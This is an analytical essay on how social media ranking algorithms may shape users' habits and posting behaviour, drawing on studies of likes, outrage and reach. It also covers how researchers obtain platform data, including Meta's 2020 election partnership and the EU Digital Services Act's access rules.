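All of these experiments restricted or removed whole apps, so they can't show how much of a habit comes from ranking. Someone who leaves Facebook loses its ranked feed, but also her groups, her relatives' photographs and a place to post about a birthday. Any of these might have brought her back each day.

Experiments that change only the feed come closer to isolating the effect of ranking. People used Facebook and Instagram much less with a chronological feed, and people in India spent 35% less time on an app when it showed them random posts instead of ranked ones. Ranking can increase use while it is switched on, but these results don't show that it creates a habit. To test that, researchers would need to give both groups the same feed afterward and see whether their use still differed.

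The habit model predicts what such a test might find. Suppose a new ranking makes an app more appealing and initially adds 10 minutes to a user's daily time on it. With the 2020 estimates of ρ and λ, the increase would eventually grow to about 20 minutes a day as her habit stock built up. If the platform then restored the old ranking, 10 of those minutes would disappear immediately. She would still use the app about 10 minutes a day more than before the new ranking over the first three weeks, 6 over the next three and 4 over the three after that. The researchers estimated ρ and λ by paying people to use several apps less, so the numbers for a change in ranking could be quite different.

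Even if ranking creates a habit, people may be happy to have it. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues distinguish between engaging features and addictive ones. Both increase the time people spend on an app, but people choosing in advance would prefer to keep an engaging feature and do without an addictive one, even though they use it when it is there.

To help test which description fits a ranked feed, researchers could randomly assign people to ranked or chronological feeds and let everyone set time limits. If ranking mainly adds temptation, people with ranked feeds should try to cut their use by more and pay more to keep the time-limit tool. If ranking mainly makes the app better, they may use it for longer without wanting more help to stop. Researchers could also ask people each Sunday which feed they want for the coming week, then let them switch whenever they open the app. Someone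 who repeatedly chooses the chronological feed on Sunday and switches back to the ranked one during the week would show a self-control problem with the ranking itself.

A law in New York could provide a natural experiment on ranking. The SAFE for Kids Act prohibits platforms from giving under-18s an algorithmic feed without a parent's consent, but lets teenagers keep using the app. Researchers could compare changes in teenagers' use in New York with changes in states that have no such law. Parents who consent may differ from those who refuse, so the comparison should include all teenagers in each state, whichever feed they get.

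## How likes and reach change what users post

People who post on social media learn from likes which of their posts are popular. Suppose Ruth starts posting about cooking. A recipe gets 5 likes, while a complaint about food bloggers who ramble before the recipe gets 20. She may well post more complaints. Psychologists call it reinforcement when people repeat behaviour that brings rewards.

Ranking matters here because it helps to set the size of the reward:

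likes = number of people who see the post × fraction of them who like it

Suppose a platform shows Ruth's recipe to 100 people and her complaint to 400, because complaints get more replies. If 5% of viewers like each post, the recipe gets 5 likes and the complaint gets 20. Ruth could easily conclude that readers prefer complaints, even though they liked both posts at the same rate. Ranking could therefore change what people post without changing what anyone wants to read.

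### Outrage on Twitter

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, looked for this kind of learning in expressions of moral outrage. They define these as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, combined with blame or a wish to punish. They collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger whom United Airlines forcibly removed from an overbooked plane in 2017. They identified tweets expressing outrage with a classifier that was right about 75% of the time.

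When the likes and shares for a user's outrage doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. This estimate accounts for how often people tweeted, their follower count, their outrage over the previous week and the feedback on their other tweets. The effect was smaller among people who had been tweeting longer, which fits reinforcement because they had already had time to learn what their followers liked.

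However, a scandal may bring a user more likes on Tuesday and also give them more to be angry about on Wednesday. The result held when the researchers accounted for events that affected everyone on a given day, but this doesn't account for scandals that only some users follow. So they also ran two experiments, each with 120 people.

Participants first read 12 political tweets from a supposed new network. For half the participants, nine of the tweets expressed outrage, and for the other half none did. All participants then chose 30 times whether to repost an outraged tweet or a neutral one, and saw how many likes each choice earned.

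In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average than neutral ones for all participants. People who had read only neutral tweets favoured neutral ones at first, by odds of 1.7 to 1, but their odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10% with each choice. People who had read mostly outraged tweets had already picked up the network's norms from its feed. They chose outrage the first time by odds of nearly 5 to 1, and their odds of choosing it rose by only 4% with each choice.

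In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes in the group that had read only neutral ones, and those participants learned to choose neutral tweets more often. So likes can reinforce neutral posts as well as outraged ones.

Brady and colleagues told participants to learn what the network liked and offered them bonuses for likes. The experiments show that people can use likes to work out what to post, but not how much people care about likes when they aren't paid for them. Participants also reposted messages other people had written, which they didn't have to agree with.

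### A model of when people post

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) studied the timing of posts by adapting a theory about animals that press levers for food. When an animal is earning food at a high rate, it loses more by pausing, so it should press faster. Similarly, someone whose posts earn many likes loses more by waiting, so they should post again sooner.

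In their model, τ is the time since the user's previous post and R is the number of likes the new post gets. R̄ is the user's running estimate of how quickly posting brings rewards, and C is how much effort posting costs her. After each post, she compares the likes with what she gave up to get them:

δ = R − C/τ − R̄ × τ

The term C/τ is the cost of effort, which is higher when posts come close together. The term R̄ × τ is the cost of waiting. If δ is positive, the post did better than expected. She then updates her estimate of the reward rate and her "policy", which governs how long she waits:

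new R̄ = R̄ + α × δ

new policy = policy + α × (τ − previous τ) × δ

Her average wait before the next post is e^(policy − α × R̄), where α is her learning rate and R̄ is her estimate of the reward rate. She will therefore post sooner if her last wait was shorter than the one before and brought a better result than expected, or if R̄ has risen.

In an invented example, C is 2, R̄ is 3 and α is 0.1. Ruth waits two days to post, after waiting three days the previous time, and gets 10 likes. Then δ is 10 − 1 − 6 = 3. Her estimate of the reward rate rises to 3.3 and her policy falls by 0.3, which shortens her average wait by 28%.

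The researchers fitted the model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums, one each for men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. For about 70% of the Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. The gaps between Instagram posts were about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when the estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums they were 8–18% shorter.

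Likes may not have caused all of this difference, because someone on holiday may take better photographs and also post more of them. In an experiment, 176 people shared memes for 25 minutes. Halfway through, the researchers raised or lowered the number of likes each person received. The gaps between posts were 10.9% longer when posts received 0–9 likes than when they received 10–19. This is good evidence that likes affect how soon people post again, at least over a few minutes, but the model doesn't cover what they post.

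### What later studies found

Research since 2021 gives stronger evidence that feedback increases how much people post than that it makes them repeat what worked. Srinivasan (2023) used data on two billion Reddit posts and a sample from TikTok, and found that people whose posts went viral more than doubled their rate of posting for a month.

Ordinary success has a much smaller effect. Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2024), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, analysed 11 million Reddit posts from 2020. They matched people whose posts scored in the top quarter of their community with similar people whose posts scored in the bottom half. Over the next two weeks, the successful group posted 2.24% more per day than they otherwise would have. Their later posts also scored 57% higher, but this may partly reflect differences that the matching missed, such as recent improvement in their writing.

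The evidence conflicts on whether users repeat content that succeeded. In *Effect of Popularity Shocks on User Behaviour*, Gurjar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that people who suddenly became popular changed their posts to match the one that had succeeded, though for most of them the effects faded within days. In the Reddit study, successful authors' later posts were 0.34% less similar to the rewarded post than they would otherwise have been. Going viral is a much stronger signal than reaching the top quarter, which could explain the difference. Lambert and colleagues also measured similarity from the text as a whole, which may not capture changes in tone. If an author followed an angry post about airlines with an equally angry one about landlords, the two could be rated as dissimilar despite their shared tone.

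Ranking controls how many people see a post, and none of these studies changed that. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports a field experiment on Twitter that did. Showing some users' posts to more people increased the engagement those posts received, on average. Users' responses differed widely, and most showed no statistically significant response. An individual's posting is erratic, so a real response could easily go undetected. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a modest boost from a ranking system affects people the way going viral does.

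### Hiding popular creators

What a ranking system shows people can also affect their posting. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, with a January 2021 experiment on a video platform that had more than 380 million daily users by 2023. The platform randomly chose 15% of its most popular creators and, for eight days, withheld their videos from the recommendations of a random 10% of users. Another 10% served as the control group.

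The researchers analysed 100,000 users who had both watched and uploaded videos in the previous month. Treated users saw creators who were about 26% less popular by follower count. They spent 1.34% less time watching videos and uploaded 2.71% more of their own.

More likes are an unlikely explanation, because the experiment changed which videos treated users saw, not who saw the videos they posted. Their uploads received no more engagement per video than the control group's, and they did not gain more followers. Zeng and colleagues suggest two other reasons. People who watched less had more time to make videos, and people who saw less popular creators may have felt they had a better chance of success.

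The experiment can't separate these explanations, but a rough calculation shows that extra time alone could account for the rise in uploads. Suppose someone watches for an hour a day and uploads a video every five days. A 1.34% fall in watching time saves her 48 seconds a day, and a 2.71% rise in uploads adds one video about every six months. By then she has saved about two and a half hours, plenty of time to make a short video.

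The second explanation resembles the norm learning in Brady's experiments, in which people were guided by what others posted. But Zeng's experiment doesn't show whether people made different kinds of video. It also lasted only eight days, so the rise could have been temporary.

### The supply of posts

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, Clementson (2026) argues that research on persuasion misses an important effect of ranking. Because ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn what will spread, and this gradually changes the posts available to everyone. In Clementson's view, this helps explain how ranking can pose serious risks to the information people share even though results on short-term persuasion are mixed.

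The experiments that switched people's feeds could not detect whether ranking changes the overall mix of posts, because both groups read posts by the same authors. Each of the argument's three steps therefore needs other evidence: ranking favours certain posts, authors respond, and the overall mix changes as a result.

The first step has good support in at least one case, since Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking selected angrier political tweets. The studies of likes and reach give mixed evidence for the second step, and none of them measured the third.

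The mix of angry and calm posts could change even if no author learned to write differently. Suppose 100 angry authors and 900 calm ones each post once a day, so 10% of posts are angry. A new ranking then gives angry posts more reach. The angry authors post 20% more often, and 90 of the calm ones stop posting. Angry posts now make up 120 of 930, or nearly 13%, although nobody has changed their tone. Studies that track what individual authors write would miss this change.

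Brady's 2–3% estimate describes what follows a doubling of feedback. Feedback can't keep doubling, so projecting the estimate forward day after day would be a mistake. If a new ranking permanently doubled the likes for outrage, users would come to expect the higher number, and their outrage would probably level off.

Platforms have considered how creators respond to feedback when designing their rankings. *Feedback Shaping* (2021), a paper from LinkedIn, proposes estimating how sensitive each creator is to feedback and using this to encourage more posting. A system built on that idea would be designed to influence what its users do, and a similar method could also encourage particular kinds of post.

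A change in what users post matters less if readers are hard to persuade. According to AdNews's *STUDY: Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (2026), an experiment with more than 15,000 users cut their exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for three months without measurably changing their beliefs. A modest increase in such material probably wouldn't change beliefs much over a similar period either. In Kalra's experiment in India, the toxicity of people's feeds also had little influence on the mix of posts they shared. Clementson's case is therefore stronger for effects that take years or don't depend on persuading anyone.

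Social media posts can give readers a false impression of what other people feel. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they were when they posted, and asked observers to judge the same thing from the posts. Observers thought the users were more outraged than the users reported. If ranking increases the number of outraged posts, readers may come to believe that their opponents are angrier than they are.

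### Strategy and conviction

When Ruth posts more complaints, she may have become more annoyed with food bloggers, or she may have learned that complaints get likes. In the second case, she wants likes as much as she did before, and only her beliefs about her audience have changed. *Posting Politics*, a 2025 dissertation on the supply side of social media, models a purely strategic version of this, in which two producers each adjust their content to get the most reach given what the other posts, and neither needs to believe what they post.

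Studies of likes show that feedback can change how often people post and, less consistently, what they post, but they have not shown that it changes people's convictions. Brady and colleagues (2021) say their conclusions apply to expressions of outrage and not to the emotion itself, which they could not measure. They suggest that moderate people who are repeatedly rewarded for expressing outrage might become less moderate, but testing this would require following people's attitudes over time.

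Gurjar found that most people soon stopped imitating their popular posts, so the imitation looks more like strategy than a new conviction. Even a lasting change in someone's posts would not prove that their convictions had changed, because they might keep up the style out of habit or to please the followers it attracted.

A longer experiment could help tell these apart. Researchers could randomly give some users extra reach for one kind of post for several months, then give all their posts equal reach and tell them so. They would also ask these users privately about their opinions before the experiment, when the extra reach ended, and some months later.

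| What changed | Posts after reach is equal | Private opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Return towards the old mix | No change |
| Posting habit | Stay different for a while | No change |
| Conviction | Likely to stay different | Change, and stay changed |

Manipulating people's political posts without their knowledge would raise ethical problems. Brady and colleagues suggest recruiting users who agree in advance that researchers may alter the feedback they receive. But those users would know their likes might not be genuine, and might pay less attention to them.

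## Who can get the data, and how that limits the findings

To show that a ranking system has changed what people want, researchers need a record of what it showed each person and what they clicked. They also need enough control over the ranking to assign feeds at random and later give everyone the same one. They need to follow people for months, because tastes and habits can take that long to form, and to know what happened away from the platform, such as whether people changed their opinions or moved to another app.

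| Source of data | Items shown | Control of ranking | Months of follow-up | Effects off the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership with the company | Yes | As far as the company allows | Yes | With surveys |
| Research interface for public posts | No | No | Yes, but posts disappear | No |
| Bots | Yes, for the bots | No | Difficult, as platforms ban them | None, as no person is involved |
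| Browser extension | Yes, usually on desktop only | Can hide, add or reorder posts | Possible but expensive | With surveys |
| Data donation | Partly | No | Yes, looking back | With surveys |
| Legal access to internal data | Yes, in principle | No | Yes, in principle | Only if linked to surveys |

The random-feed experiment in India had all four, although Kalra has not published what people did on the platform after their normal feeds returned. The experiment was possible only because a company agreed to change two million people's feeds.

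### What Meta allowed in 2020

When Facebook (2020) announced the election studies, it promised that researchers would register their plans in advance, ask participants for explicit consent and publish in journals anyone could read. The company, now called Meta, also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the work and comment on it publicly.

Wagner observed more than 500 hours of meetings and concluded in *Science* (2023) that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the partnership was not a model for others because the academics had only "independence by permission". He explained his reservations in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), by contrast, describes the academics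 as fully independent.

Meta paid for the study. The academics chose the methods and had the final say on the conclusions, but Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. Academics who work with platforms often become temporary employees, which gives them access to raw data. These academics took no money from Meta in order to stay independent, so they could not see individual users' raw data. They checked the code and sometimes watched on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it.

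Some academics wanted to design new changes to the platform and test whether they reduced polarisation, but Meta refused. The experiments could therefore show the effects of removing or weakening parts of Facebook's existing ranking, but not the effects of a quite different ranking.

Meta also refused to give one team individual-level data on who was connected to whom. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data, and that another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a sign that Meta had held something back. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. Data on connections would have been useful because an algorithm can have a lasting effect on a feed by changing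 whom people follow, as the X experiment later showed.

The project planned 17 papers. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. Experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals, which are ordinary reasons to start with them. The order doesn't make the results less accurate, but it meant the public heard about the null results first. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made claims about them that Wagner thought went beyond the evidence.

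The opportunity arose only in the spring of 2020, so the team had to design everything within months. Wagner said the study would ideally have begun nearly two years before the election, with some people changing feeds early and others late. That would have shown whether the effect of a feed depends on how close the election is.

### An anonymous partner, or none

Bad publicity was a greater risk to the Indian company than a loss of secrecy. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports that Kalra's agreement with the company did not restrict publication of the results, because she kept its name secret and protected users' privacy. The company also kept her control group out of its other tests, whereas Meta's control group received emergency changes to the ranking during the election.

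The company would not target hateful posts directly because it did not want to take a partisan stance or be accused of suppressing free speech. Kalra had to use random feeds instead. This treatment, which she calls "a blunt instrument", changed much more than users' exposure to hateful posts.

Users had consented to experiments only by accepting the platform's terms of service, and they didn't know they were in one. This avoids the problems of recruiting volunteers, who may be unusual and may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. But many people accept such terms without reading them, so their consent was much weaker than that of Meta's participants. The platform's anonymity also makes it harder for other researchers to repeat the experiment or check it against what they know about the platform.

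Gauthier and colleagues didn't need X's permission because X already let users choose between two feeds. But they had no access to X's logs, so they relied on surveys, public follow lists and a browser extension for desktop computers. At the end of the study, they had a record of the feed for only about 12% of participants, and no record of what people saw on their phones.

European law may make this design possible on other platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender that isn't based on profiling users (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers could pay a randomly chosen half of their volunteers to use that option for several months, then ask all of them to use it for a week. That final week would be close to a same-feed comparison, although differences in whom people followed could still affect what they saw.

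### The loss of public tools

Researchers used to get much of their data through free public tools. In 2023, Twitter withdrew its free research interface, which let software request posts in bulk, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) argues that independent evidence has become harder to get just as demand for it grows. In August 2026, for example, Meta agreed to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers, subject to a court's approval. These changes could provide excellent evidence about habit, but only if someone outside the company can measure how teenagers respond.

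Public tools gave researchers posts and likes but never what each person saw, which is the most important record for studying taste. The loss of these tools harms research on what people post, such as Brady's study of outrage on Twitter, more than research on taste.

The official replacements are incomplete. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, cites findings that research interfaces omit about half of what users see in Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's For You feed. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts become inaccessible within weeks. Meta and TikTok also require researchers to delete posts that the platforms later remove, which makes old studies hard to check. Some platforms ask to see drafts before publication, according to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026).

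Donated TikTok histories have a similar weakness, because they contain links to videos and not the videos. Once a link expires, researchers may be unable to tell what the person watched.

### A legal right to data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers. The National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that 28 services are covered, including the three in its title. Those three have until January 2027 to comply.

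Article 40 has separate rules for public and internal data. Under Article 40(12), which took effect in 2023, researchers apply directly to a platform for data that anyone can see on it, such as posts and their likes. Under Article 40(4), which came fully into effect in October 2025, a national regulator has to approve requests for internal data. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*, a report on a meeting in Paris in November 2026, lists what individual users were shown and the results of tests on algorithms as examples of internal data.

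To get internal data, applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, show that they can keep the data secure and promise to publish their results free of charge. They can live anywhere, but their research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being. A study of compulsive late-night scrolling could qualify fairly easily, but a study of whether a recommender had changed people's taste in music would be harder to justify.

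Suppose a sociologist in Amsterdam wants to know what TikTok showed a group of users over a year. She can apply through the Dutch regulator, which gives a preliminary opinion and forwards the application to the regulator in Ireland, where TikTok has its European base. The Irish law firm Matheson describes the remaining steps in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*. The Irish regulator decides whether she meets the conditions and, if she does, sends TikTok a formal request. TikTok can ask for changes, and the two sides may go to mediation. Even after she receives the data, the regulator can withdraw her access if she no longer meets the conditions.

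DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a real application of this kind that failed. A team applied for TikTok data through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the process. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of the seven conditions and, among other problems, gave too little evidence of the team's independence from commercial interests.

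Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had obtained internal data at that point. In mid-September, regulators had still not approved any applications, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which summarises a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. By then, the route had been open for almost eleven months without producing a study. The Commission began evaluating the whole Act on 4 December and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

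Funding is also an obstacle. According to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), researchers need data to win grants, but they need grants to pay for the long process of getting data.

Article 40 gives researchers data but no control over the ranking, so the most valuable records may be those of experiments that platforms have already run. If a platform gave some users a new ranking for six months and then returned them to the old one, its logs could show what those users and the others were offered and chose afterwards. But researchers have to know about such a test before they can request its records. Platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data to help researchers find what to request, though Bruns describes the catalogues so far as highly superficial.

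### Fines and lawsuits

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act, including €40 million for failing to give researchers access to public data. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the Commission found X accepted only 4.7% of requests. Marsh and Seiling (2026) point out in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the researchers X did accept were offered access equivalent to a package it sold to anyone for $5,000 a month.

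Researchers have also gone to court to get data. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, unlimited access to public data until the end of June to study risks around Hungary's elections. The ruling confirmed that researchers can sue in the country where they work. The same organisation had lost an earlier case about German elections because the court thought it had waited too long.

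In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to provide generous volumes of data for free, process applications faster and state in its terms that eligible researchers may collect public data automatically. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, doubts that these changes will last and notes that the published details don't explain how the new vetting will work.

The European Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok in October 2025 for making public data too difficult to obtain. Companies can respond to such findings or offer binding commitments before a final decision. The Commission's May 2026 summary of its enforcement of researchers' access to public data listed only one fine, the one against X.

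TikTok seems to approve a far larger share of requests than X. Bruns reported in March 2026 that TikTok had approved about three-quarters of applications, while X had rejected about three-quarters. But even approved researchers get incomplete data, because TikTok's research interface omits many of the videos that users see. These cases all concern public data, so even perfect compliance would not reveal what a ranking system had shown to any particular person.

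### What court filings revealed

Lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta and other social media companies have obtained internal documents. Some describe Project Mercury, a study in which Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen to measure the effects of leaving Facebook. Morris writes in *Allegations against Meta* that the study was also meant to examine polarisation and people's news habits.

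People who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. A court filing alleges that Meta then stopped the research and internally dismissed the results as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that a staff member privately disagreed, writing that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. HackerNoon reports that Meta says it ended the study because the methods were flawed.

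Meta's objection may have some merit. People who have read that Facebook makes users unhappy may expect to feel better without it, and that expectation could affect both how they feel and how they answer a survey. But the same problem affects every experiment that pays people to leave a platform, including the published ones. Lawyers for the school districts also chose which documents to quote, and the reports do not give the size of the effects. The allegation is therefore stronger evidence about how Meta handled an unwelcome result than about how much Facebook affects people's mood.

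Meta has not suppressed every result of this kind, since it worked with Allcott and colleagues on the deactivation experiment published in 2025.

Selective publication can mislead even if every published study is sound. Suppose a company runs ten experiments on whether leaving its app improves people's mood. The true effect is 0.05 standard deviations, but chance spreads the ten estimates evenly from −0.04 to 0.14. If the company publishes only the five lowest, their average will be zero. Readers can't assume that hidden results are all unflattering, though. Companies may also keep flattering results secret, since a successful ranking method is valuable to competitors.

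### What gets studied

Access also affects which questions researchers can answer. Elections attract public concern, funding and legal attention, so independent experiments have concentrated on politics, mainly in the United States. Meta limited its partnership to that country and to academics connected with an earlier data-sharing project, most of whom studied American politics. Much of the large-scale experimental evidence on music, film and shopping comes from companies such as Netflix or from academics working with them.

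Browser extensions and older browsing panels mostly record activity on desktop computers, but most TikTok traffic comes from mobile devices. A desktop study of YouTube may miss much of the time people spend on Shorts, as well as phone habits such as opening an app in bed or at a bus stop.

Independent experiments are usually short, like Gauthier's seven-week study, because researchers have to pay participants and keep them from dropping out. The longest experiments, at Pandora and on the Indian platform, took place inside companies that could change what people received without recruiting anyone. Independent researchers therefore have the most trouble studying slow changes in taste, which are the most important ones for this question.

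### The case for limits

Platforms have good reasons to protect some of this data. A list of every video a person has watched can reveal her religion, health or sexuality, even if her name is removed. User data has also been misused before. In the 2010s an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Detailed information about a ranking system could also help spammers exploit it or competitors copy it.

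During consultations on the EU's rules, platforms argued that researchers might handle sensitive data carelessly. Bruns notes that the same platforms regularly sell such data. This weakens their argument, but the risk remains for users, who may not want anyone else to have their viewing histories.

Protecting privacy can also remove evidence a study needs. If a platform records only the day someone watched each video, researchers can't detect a new habit of watching at 2 a.m. If it removes videos with few viewers because they might identify someone, it may hide a growing taste for an obscure kind of folk music.

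One solution is to let researchers analyse the data in a secure system without taking a copy. Meta's partnership worked somewhat like this, but Meta controlled the system and decided which data to provide. A public body could run such a system instead. France already has a body like this for government records. Its statistical confidentiality committee considers about 750 requests a year and gives access to 579 sources of administrative data, according to Alliancy.

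Researchers would still depend on platforms to supply complete and accurate records. Mosnar and colleagues found, using bots, that the records TikTok provides can be incomplete. Researchers could check a platform's records by asking volunteers to install a tool that captures what appears on their screens, then comparing a few weeks of those recordings with the platform's logs for the same accounts.
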